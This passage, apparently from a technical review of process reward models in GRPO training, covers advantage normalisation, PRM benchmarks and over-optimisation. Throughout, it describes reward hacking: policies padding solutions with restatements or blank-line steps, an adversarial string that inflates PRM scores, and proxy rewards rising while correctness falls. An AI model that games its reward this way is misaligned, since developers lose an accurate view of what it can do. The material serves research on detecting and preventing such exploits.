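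In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard this as a fundamental flaw of GRPO with graded rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions is correct, with a reward of 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. In a batch from early in training, 18% of the responses were wrong and still had a positive advantage. In their worked example, a wrong response has a reward of −1 in a group with a mean of −1.125, so its advantage is +0.125 before any division by the standard deviation. A group of eight wrong responses, seven with a reward of −1 and one with −2, would have this mean, and the update would encourage the seven. These rewards don't come from a PRM, but a PRM's step scores have the same effect on an all-fail prompt because they also grade failures.

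Garg and colleagues propose using a fixed correctness threshold as the baseline whenever the group's mean falls below it. The threshold is zero in their task, which changes the advantage in the example from +0.125 to −1. After training on code, their method reached 90.1% on mathematics, against 88.8% for GRPO, when each was scored on the best of 16 attempts. On code, its average accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's (65.5% against 67.1%).

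However, the sign of an advantage matters less than Garg and colleagues' argument suggests. On a prompt where every group falls below the threshold, the threshold is a constant subtracted from every reward, so it drops out of the average update. Averaged over many groups, and leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, their baseline and the group's mean therefore move the policy in the same direction, towards whichever failures have the higher scores. The two baselines differ in the effect of a single group, because with the threshold every sampled failure loses probability to responses that weren't in the sample, some of which may be correct.

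Ranking response D above response C is useful because moving the policy from C towards D brings it closer to solving the fraction problem. Response D solves the equation correctly but then reports the denominator. Making D more likely also makes its first three steps more likely, and those steps also occur in correct solutions.

But the highest-scoring failure may be a fluent attempt at a method that can't work. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time by an unusual method, and the PRM gives a higher score to a familiar method that always fails. Reinforcing the familiar method makes the unusual one less likely. If the success rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that a group of eight samples contains a success falls from 7.7% to 3.9%. The outcome check can then correct the mistake in only half as many groups, while the PRM reinforces it in almost every group. On an easier prompt,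 successes would be frequent enough for the outcome check to correct the policy.

### Two propositions about one calculation

On an all-fail prompt, as the example with four responses showed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels whatever weight a developer gives the step scores. The general reason takes one line. Let $x_i$ be the numbers that the algorithm normalises, and replace each of them with $a x_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\bar{x} + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so the advantage is

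$$\frac{(a x_i + b) - (a\bar{x} + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sigma},$$

the same as before. Take four failed responses with returns (total rewards) of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Coefficient | Returns after multiplication | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.0224 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0008 | 0.000224 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

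Two papers present this fact as a proposition. Agrawal and colleagues treat it as a safeguard, because if the policy learns a style that uniformly raises or stretches the rewards of all its responses to a prompt, the advantages stay the same and the policy gains nothing. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, treats it as a hazard, because shrinking the coefficient of an added reward doesn't reduce that reward's influence on prompts where every sample fails.

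Wang's experiments use agents that carry out tasks over many steps, such as simulated household chores. At each step, the model predicts features of its next observation, and a simple rule scores the prediction between 0 and 1. The added reward is the change in this score from one step to the next, multiplied by a coefficient of 0.1. These changes add up to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, whereas completing a task earns 10. When every attempt in a group fails, none earns the 10, and the normalisation magnifies the small differences that remain. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and measured advantages of up to about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 respectively. All three runs ended with almost no successful attempts. Because the added reward comes from a rule, these runs are evidence about the normalisation but not about PRM errors.

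The cancellation depends on two conditions. First, the small constant that software usually adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero must be much smaller than the standard deviation itself. Wang's constant is 0.000001, which would shrink the values in the second row of the table by less than half a percent. A constant of 0.0001 would shrink them by about a third. Second, nothing else in the reward can differ between the failed attempts. Wang's agents also received a penalty for invalid actions. If the penalty varies much more than the added reward, the advantages follow the penalty instead. The coefficient has a substantial effect only when the two vary by similar amounts.

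Wang's software produces advantages of 7 or more, compared with a maximum of 1.34 in the table above, because it pools every step of every attempt before normalising. Among $n$ pooled numbers, no advantage can exceed about $\sqrt{n-1}$. That limit is 2.6 for eight whole responses and about 14 for the roughly 200 steps in one of Wang's groups. VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, also pools steps. With eight responses of ten steps each, a single unusual step could get an advantage of up to 8.9, more than three times what a lone correct response gets in a group of eight.

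Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division, so the coefficient scales the advantages again. In the example, the advantages would run from −0.03 to +0.03 with a coefficient of 0.1 and from −0.0003 to +0.0003 with 0.001. Adding the same amount to every response's reward would still leave the advantages unchanged.

The safeguard that Agrawal and colleagues describe removes the incentive for the flattering style only once every response in the group has it. Before that, responses with the style score higher than those without it, and each update makes the style more common.

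They also contrast VeriGate with training on a merged score, which they say generally lacks this invariance. That is true of the raw merged score, but GRPO also normalises merged scores within the group. If the PRM adds 0.1 to every step score, the minimum score of every response rises by 0.1 and the shift cancels. The shift doesn't cancel when the step scores are multiplied together, or in VeriGate's own rewards.

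### When the number of remaining steps decides

Agrawal and colleagues' proposition is about shifts in the cumulated reward, which is the sum of the scores from a given step to the end of the response. A uniform shift in the step scores doesn't cancel, because summing multiplies it by the number of steps left.

Suppose a group consists of two failed responses, one with two steps and the other with four, and the PRM gives every step 0.8. It sees no difference in quality anywhere. VeriGate pools the six cumulated rewards, whose mean is 1.73 and standard deviation 0.85:

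| Response | Cumulated rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1.6, 0.8 | −0.16, −1.09 |
| Four steps | 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 | +1.72, +0.78, −0.16, −1.09 |

These advantages depend only on the number of steps left. At the second step, the shorter response gives its answer and receives an advantage of −1.09, while the longer one continues and receives +0.78, so the update favours continuing. Replacing the score of 0.8 with any other positive score would give the same advantages.

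The effect can outweigh a real difference in quality. If the short response's two steps score 0.9 each and the long response's four steps score only 0.5 each, the first step of the short response gets +0.98 and the first step of the long one gets +1.36. Training then reinforces the start of the long response more strongly, even though the PRM rates its steps lower.

All of this depends on the scores being positive. If every step scored −0.8, all the signs would flip and the update would favour short responses. Agrawal and colleagues describe their step scores as softmax-normalised, which puts them between 0 and 1, so an extra step can only add to the sum. Subtracting 0.5 from each score would make steps below 0.5 count against a response, but a policy could still gain by adding steps that the PRM scores above 0.5. Their software splits responses into steps at blank lines, so a policy can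 raise its step count by spacing out the same text. The length limit caps how many steps it can add.

*DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores before adding them up, so a uniform shift cancels and every advantage in the example above would be zero. Length can still matter, because a response gains from each additional step that scores above the group's average.

An accurate PRM would largely remove the problem in VeriGate as well. If every step after the first mistake scored zero, extra steps there would add nothing, and the cumulated reward at the start of a response would equal the number of correct steps before the mistake. Ranking failures by this number makes sense, although a solution that splits the same correct reasoning into more steps would still have an advantage. But PRMs such as the one trained by Lightman and colleagues have had no labels for text after the first mistake, so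 their training does not ensure that they score it near zero. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on a merged score instead, they found that wrong responses with high PRM scores tended to have more steps than those with low scores.

### A barrier that accurate step scores can remove

The theoretical case for step scores is strong on prompts where the model has almost no chance of sampling a correct response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, compare outcome and process rewards in a simplified language model. A response has $N$ tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of $k$, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. The outcome reward is 1 if all the tokens are correct. The process reward is given after every token and is 1 if all the tokens so far are correct.

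With outcome rewards, the number of checks needed grows with $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) produces the whole correct response. If the base model does no better than random guessing on a prompt, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no method restricted to outcome rewards can do substantially better. They call this the base model barrier. To reach an expected error of ε, their bounds on the number of checks are, up to logarithmic factors,

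$$\frac{k^N + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2} \quad \text{with outcome rewards, and} \quad \frac{Nk + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2} \quad \text{with process rewards.}$$

γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. With a vocabulary of $k = 32$ tokens and responses of $N = 128$ tokens, $Nk$ is 4,096, while $k^N$ has 193 digits.

Similarly, someone opening a combination lock who learns only whether the whole combination is right may have to try every combination, but if each dial clicks at its correct position, they can set the dials one at a time. The algorithm behind the second bound first samples a complete response. If that is wrong, it similarly builds another token by token, redrawing each token until the process reward accepts it or the allowed number of tries runs out. The policy then trains on the result.

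They also ran a small simulation with those values of $k$ and $N$, using ordinary policy gradient without the token-by-token search. For 4 of the 32 types of prompt, the base model's probability of a correct response was below one in a trillion. Outcome rewards left it at practically zero for all four, while process rewards raised the average. Even without the search, exact step-by-step feedback can teach a policy to produce responses that it would practically never have sampled whole.

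How far this result carries over to a PRM depends on its assumptions. The proof covers a model that learns only its final linear layer on top of fixed features. Real mathematics problems usually have many correct solutions, so a process reward can't compare each token with a single right answer. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the process reward never makes a mistake. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn such a reward efficiently and how to deal with noisy responses. The barrier in the proof is also far more extreme than the difficulty behind a typical all-fail group. A model with a 1% success rate on a prompt fails eight attempts in a row 92% of the time, but it needs only about a hundred attempts on average to succeed.

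A rough calculation shows the effect of an imperfect checker. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time when the earlier steps are right. It then writes a correct solution about once in a thousand attempts. If the model could resample each step until a perfect checker accepted it, every solution would be correct. But suppose the checker accepts every correct step and also 47% of wrong ones, the false-positive rate of the retrained PRM in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. An accepted step is then correct with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.47), or 68%, and all ten steps are correct only 2.1% of the time.

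This raises the chance that a group of eight contains a correct solution from under 1% to about 16%. The improvement comes from using the PRM to help find responses that the outcome check can then confirm. When the PRM only scores finished responses that have all failed, its false positives enter the update without that confirmation.

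## Audits of process reward models on fixed solutions

Researchers can audit a PRM without training a policy, by measuring how often it accepts wrong steps in a fixed set of solutions whose errors are already marked. The PRM scores each step, and a cut-off, often 0.5, determines whether the step is accepted. With that cut-off, the imaginary PRM in the fraction problem rejects the first step of response C (0.20) and accepts the last step of response D (0.80), which is a false positive because the step is wrong. Rejecting a correct step is a false negative.

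### Two benchmarks

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, assembled 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from GSM8K and MATH, and from two harder, olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one. A solution was kept only if three experts out of at most five agreed. This rule excluded about 30% of solutions, possibly including many of the hardest.

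The PRM's answer is the first step it scores below the cut-off, or "no error" if there is none. If it correctly identifies the first wrong step in a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and accepts a share $b$ of the correct ones, its F1 score is $2ab/(a+b)$, which is zero for a PRM that accepts every solution. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is debatable whether valid algebra on a wrong number is correct. In training, however, the PRM scores those steps too.

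*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) labels every step of its solutions. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a circular argument. This produced 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. On average, a solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct. The main metric, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50.

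*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 on ProcessBench of 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 78.3 for its 72-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to find the error, scored 87.9. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result in a September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, although the paper's own method did better on the MATH problems. On PRMBench, the best models that Song and colleagues tested scored 68.8, against 83.8 for people. The highest-scoring prompted models in both tests date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well newer ones would do.

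### Lenient and strict PRMs

The average scores don't show which kind of error a PRM makes. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues list the two rates separately for PRMBench. The last column, added here, is the average of the two rates, which is 50% both for random guessing and for a model that accepts everything.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
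| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |

On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 95% of correct steps but rejects only 31% of the steps marked as errors. Some of the marked steps are redundant or circular rather than false, and by the benchmark's counts these make up a little over a quarter of the total. Even if the PRM accepted all of these, it must also have accepted about 58% of the rest.

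Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues trace this leniency to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong even if its other steps are correct. A PRM that could not tell good steps from bad would minimise its cross-entropy loss by scoring every step 0.731, and a cut-off of 0.5 would then accept them all. With that cut-off, a PRM trained on these labels should reject a step only when the evidence favours "wrong" by more than 2.7 to 1.

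This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on different data, so the proportions in PRM800K can't directly account for its errors, though its own training labels may have been just as imbalanced. As a control, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the PRM further with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, and its false-positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. If imbalance were the main cause, one would expect a larger drop, unless the extra training was too short to undo the original bias.

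GenPRM is a clearer exception to the common pattern of leniency. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it rejects almost half of the correct steps. ThinkPRM works in a similar way but is lenient, so the format alone doesn't explain GenPRM's strictness. Song and colleagues found another strict PRM, Skywork-7B, which accepted 30% of correct steps and rejected 80% of wrong ones.

The averages for GenPRM and the Qwen PRM are almost equal. By this measure, they distinguish correct steps from wrong ones about equally well and differ mainly in how often they accept a step. That difference matters less in training than in an audit, because policy updates don't use the cut-off, and an error shared by all the merged scores in a group cancels out. In training, the PRM needs to rank responses to the same prompt correctly, which a false-positive rate measures only indirectly.

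### Labels estimated from continuations

Labelling steps by their continuations also causes errors. A wrong step can be labelled correct if a continuation fixes the mistake, as one did for response B, or makes a second mistake that cancels it. Correct answers that follow a wrong step are common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH.

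Zhang and colleagues compared label sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each. The last column gives the accuracy when the PRM picks one of eight sampled solutions, averaged over seven mathematics tests.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% |
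| Continuations (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |

The human labels gave the best error detection despite covering the fewest solutions. The PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own continuation labels did reasonably well on GSM8K, locating 62.3% of the errors and passing 91.2% of the correct solutions. It did badly at both on Omni-MATH, as expected if continuations from wrong steps sometimes succeed and continuations from sound steps often fail.

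The PRMs rank differently when they pick the best of eight solutions. The PRM with the best error detection came third, and all four did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues point out that this test scores only final answers, so it does not penalise a PRM for overlooking bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Song and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation (−0.05) between seven PRMs' scores on PRMBench and their success at choosing among eight solutions. The PRMs differed little in how well they chose among solutions, so this is weak evidence, but a PRM's rank on one test need not match its rank on the other.

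Some process reward models (PRMs) seem to judge mainly the final answer. Math-Shepherd's PRM and three others gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. On a prompt where every sample fails, such a PRM would largely rank the responses by how plausible their wrong answers look.

To clean up the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and a judging model agreed on where its first error was. In their first trial, this filter kept about 40% of the solutions, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They used the filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which located the error in 56.0% of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach the correct answer through a wrong step, compared with 1.2% for the same base model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels.

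### Harder problems

Even this PRM does worse as the problems get harder:

| ProcessBench problems | Errors located | Correct solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0% | 96.4% | 82.4 |
| MATH | 68.0% | 90.4% | 77.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.7% | 85.5% | 67.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 55.2% | 83.0% | 66.3 |

Agrawal, Liu and Huang found a similar decline when they multiplied each response's step scores and compared the product with whether the response was correct. The products matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on OlympiadBench, and least well on DAPO-MATH, where the two Qwen policies in the VeriGate experiments failed every sample on about four prompts in five. Many correct solutions to the harder problems got low scores.

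Part of this may come from multiplying the step scores. Ten steps that score 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, and twenty have a product of 0.36, so longer solutions score lower even if the PRM is equally accurate on every step. Harder problems usually need longer solutions. Low scores for correct solutions do little direct harm on all-fail prompts, because a correct solution appears there only if the outcome check has wrongly failed it.

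The falling share of errors that PRMs locate matters more when every sample fails, because a PRM can hardly rank wrong solutions if it doesn't detect where each one goes wrong. But neither benchmark asks a PRM to rank several failed attempts at one problem, so neither tests this directly. A PRM could miss the exact step where each attempt goes wrong and still rank the attempts sensibly. It could also find the error in most attempts but overrate one, which would then get the largest advantage.

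### Padded, reworded and altered solutions

Ordinary audits use solutions that were not written to score well with the PRM. Two studies from 2026 come closer to training conditions by altering solutions and measuring how the scores change. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made changes that preserve the final answer, such as adding steps that only restate earlier ones, reordering independent steps, or inserting words like "clearly". They tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions.

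Padding with restatements raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of the solutions. The 10% threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts. Many solutions may have started with low scores, since Shihab and colleagues deliberately put errors into half of those they generated. The 47.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how large the increases were in absolute terms. Math-Shepherd's PRM was more sensitive to order, and reordering lowered the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.152, from 0.381.

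The effect of padding on a solution's score also depends on how the step scores are combined. Shihab and colleagues prove that padding raises an average if and only if the added steps score higher on average than the original ones. For example, adding four restatements that score 0.90 to four steps that average 0.60 raises the average to 0.75. If the combined score is the minimum, an added step can't raise it directly, although it might change how the PRM scores the steps that follow.

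Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used the minimum for the Qwen PRM and found it much steadier. They altered ProcessBench solutions, mostly without adding steps, and give these average changes in score:

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same steps in other words | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
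| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed either PRM's scores, which is reassuring. However, the Skywork PRM lowered its score only slightly for a false assumption, and the Qwen PRM gave solutions nearly the same score when there was no question. The Qwen PRM evidently uses the question when there is one, since changing the numbers lowered its score so much. But a PRM that can give a high score to a coherent solution without being shown the problem may also miss errors like the one in response D, which answers a different question.

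Tiwari and colleagues also used the PRMs' gradients to search for a 100-token string that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on these solutions and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight other flawed solutions. The search failed against the Qwen PRM, whose average on the other solutions fell from 0.29 to 0.25. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum step score protected the Qwen PRM, because a string that raised one step's score lowered others. A policy in training is less constrained than this search, however, because it can rewrite the whole solution instead of adding one fixed string.

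### Training a PRM to reject more wrong steps

PRISM, the retraining method of Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, aims to reduce false positives without new human labels. It shows the PRM a correct step and a wrong step that follow the same text, and it minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r^{+}$ is the score of the correct step and $r^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Only the gap between the two scores counts. If they are 0.85 and 0.80, this loss widens the gap, whereas cross-entropy pushes the second score towards zero even though the order is already right. The paired loss thus fits the way GRPO uses the scores.

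PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong examples. In the fraction problem, "x = 14" would be a wrong example straight after the equation, because the algebra in between is missing. These examples teach the PRM to judge whether a step follows from the text before it, but they may also teach it to penalise a solver who skips routine algebra.

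Training starts with the easiest pairs, in which the PRM already scores the correct step at least 0.5 higher than the wrong one, and moves on to pairs with smaller gaps. The paper excludes pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, on the grounds that they are too difficult to learn from reliably. These pairs include some of the PRM's worst false positives.

PRISM lowered Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% and raised its false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Its average accuracy across correct and incorrect steps rose from 63.0% to 70.1%, so the PRM did not simply become stricter. By the last round of training, the PRMScore for redundant and circular steps had risen from 52.1 to 59.7, but the score for false or contradictory steps was 71.0, the same as at the start. This may be because PRISM uses later steps as wrong examples, which trains the PRM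 to detect misplaced steps more than false ones.

PRMBench may also overstate the method's benefit, because its solutions come from PRM800K, the source of the training pairs. On ProcessBench, whose solutions come from other models, F1 hardly changed on GSM8K (81.8 to 82.4) and MATH (77.2 to 77.0), and it fell on OlympiadBench (66.7 to 64.8) and Omni-MATH (66.1 to 64.8). On OlympiadBench, the retrained PRM does seem mainly to have become stricter, since it located 58.5% of the errors, up from 54.6%, but passed only 72.6% of the correct solutions, down from 85.5%.

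Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, once with each PRM as the reward:

| Test | Policy trained on the original PRM | Policy trained on the retrained PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

The PRM that did better in the audit produced a large gain on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On MATH-500 the gain is eight problems out of 500, which could be chance, as could the small losses on Minerva and OlympiadBench. There is therefore little firm evidence of a gain on harder problems, where all-fail prompts are most common. The comparison also has no run trained on the outcome check alone, unlike the later experiments with a policy of the same size, so it can't show whether either PRM was worth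 using.

### Text from a policy in training

A PRM's false-positive rate depends on the solutions it is tested on, and training changes those solutions. Suppose that a PRM gives a score of 0.9 to one kind of wrong response, which makes up 1% of a policy's wrong responses to a prompt, and 0.3 to the rest. An audit of these responses with a cut-off of 0.5 would give a false-positive rate of 1%. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of the overrated kind by $e^{6}$, or about 400. That kind then makes up 80% of the wrong responses, so a second audit of the same PRM would give a false-positive rate of 80%.

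Neither ProcessBench nor PRMBench can reveal such a shift, because their solutions don't come from a policy trained against the PRM under test. A developer could repeat the audit during training on the policy's own responses, but each round would need new step labels. It takes much less work to score those responses with the outcome check and see whether accuracy rises along with the PRM's scores.

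## Training runs in which the learned score rises and correctness does not

Developers test for over-optimisation by training on the learned reward and measuring correctness at regular intervals with a separate check that does not affect the updates. They look for the point where the learned score keeps rising but correctness does not.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. Across 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from correct to incorrect during training, and only 4 went from incorrect to correct. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

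Comparing the learned score with overall correctness can miss some failures. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on visual reward models, reports that overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. On prompts where every sample fails, accuracy starts at zero and can't fall. If it stays flat, the policy may be exploiting the reward, or the problems may still be too hard. To find out whether training did damage, a developer also has to test the policy on other problems.

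### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they treated the judgements of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those choices. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters on a proxy's score, without a KL penalty, and used the gold model to score the same policy independently. The reward models each give one score to a whole response, so the results are not direct evidence about PRMs.

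Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. The curves rose and then fell, and a simple formula fitted them:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly they shrink (this β is not the weight of a KL penalty). The gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$, and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so their curves peaked later and higher.

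Picking the best of $n$ samples from the fixed starting policy gave a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This formula was chosen using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score would go with an expected gain of

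$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. With equal variances, half of every rise would be real, and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving towards responses unlike those the proxy had learned from.

Two of their other findings bear on PRM training. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. With a 6-billion-parameter policy, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance as with the smaller one, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

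Later work has mostly extended these curves rather than contradicted them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. If $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use and $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, they prove in a simplified model that the true gain grows roughly as

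$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation can't add true reward, because the data contain no more information about which responses are better. More data raises this limit slowly, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 11%. The law closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, but these experiments used best-of-N selection and direct reweighting of the starting policy's responses rather than reinforcement learning.

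Optimisation can also produce patterns other than a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which an imperfect proxy can lead to steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### An agent trained on its PRM

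In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) ran the test with a PRM in a system called AgentPRM. The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has 30 moves to complete a household chore, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The game determines whether the agent has succeeded, so the measure of success doesn't rely on another learned model.

Choudhury first recorded thousands of complete attempts, or rollouts. The PRM's target for an action was the average final result of the rollouts that took that action in the same situation. The PRM and the policy were both Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters. During policy training, the PRM ranked pairs of the policy's responses, and each update made the higher-ranked response more likely.

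With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, success reached 82% and then, after 400 steps, fell to 70%, while the process reward on validation tasks kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with whole-response rewards. The drop in success is stronger evidence of harm than a flat accuracy curve, because the policy got worse at tasks it had been able to do.

One possible cause is that 10,000 rollouts were too few. Choudhury also trained a PRM on 70,000 and used it in a comparison of two loss functions, which led to similar success rates. Success rates alone don't show whether the process reward had stopped tracking success, so this comparison doesn't establish how far the extra data delayed over-optimisation. The paper also describes its main runs as using 10,000 rollouts in one place and 70,000 in another. Success levelled off in every round of those runs, which Choudhury attributes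 to over-optimisation.

Another experiment gives indirect evidence that better estimates help. With 10,000 rollouts, a policy that started at 64% success dropped to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then based half of the PRM's target on a reference policy's progress values, which were estimated from 70,000 rollouts and resemble the measure Setlur and colleagues use. Success rose steadily for 700 steps and reached 82%. But Choudhury had changed both what the target measured and how much data it used, so either change could explain the improvement.

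Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, looking for a warning sign that wouldn't require measuring success. If the policy had been exploiting a quirk of one model, the others should have given its responses lower scores, but all their scores rose. Splitting the data makes the models' chance errors differ, but models of the same kind trained on similar rollouts can still share a bias. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the policy has improved.

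### PRM scores on prompts the policy could not solve

Agrawal and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the all-fail case, training on PRM scores alone as a comparison for VeriGate. They first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with ordinary GRPO for one epoch, then kept the prompts on which every sample still failed: 2,969 problems from MATH and 280 from GSM8K. In the PRM-as-outcome run, each response's reward was the product of its step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

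The PRM reward rose quickly while the outcome reward stayed nearly flat, which Agrawal and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. The flat outcome reward is not enough to show this, because it also stayed close to zero on these prompts under ordinary GRPO and under VeriGate. After training on the hard MATH problems, the PRM-trained policy also solved more of MATH-500 than the policy trained on the same problems with ordinary GRPO (36.4% against 20.0%).

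The run does show that the PRM's score can rise a long way on hard prompts without the policy producing more correct answers. *What Broke & Why* describes the same mechanism with a reward for formatting. If a policy can't yet solve the problems but can easily put an answer in the required box, it learns to produce well-formatted wrong answers.

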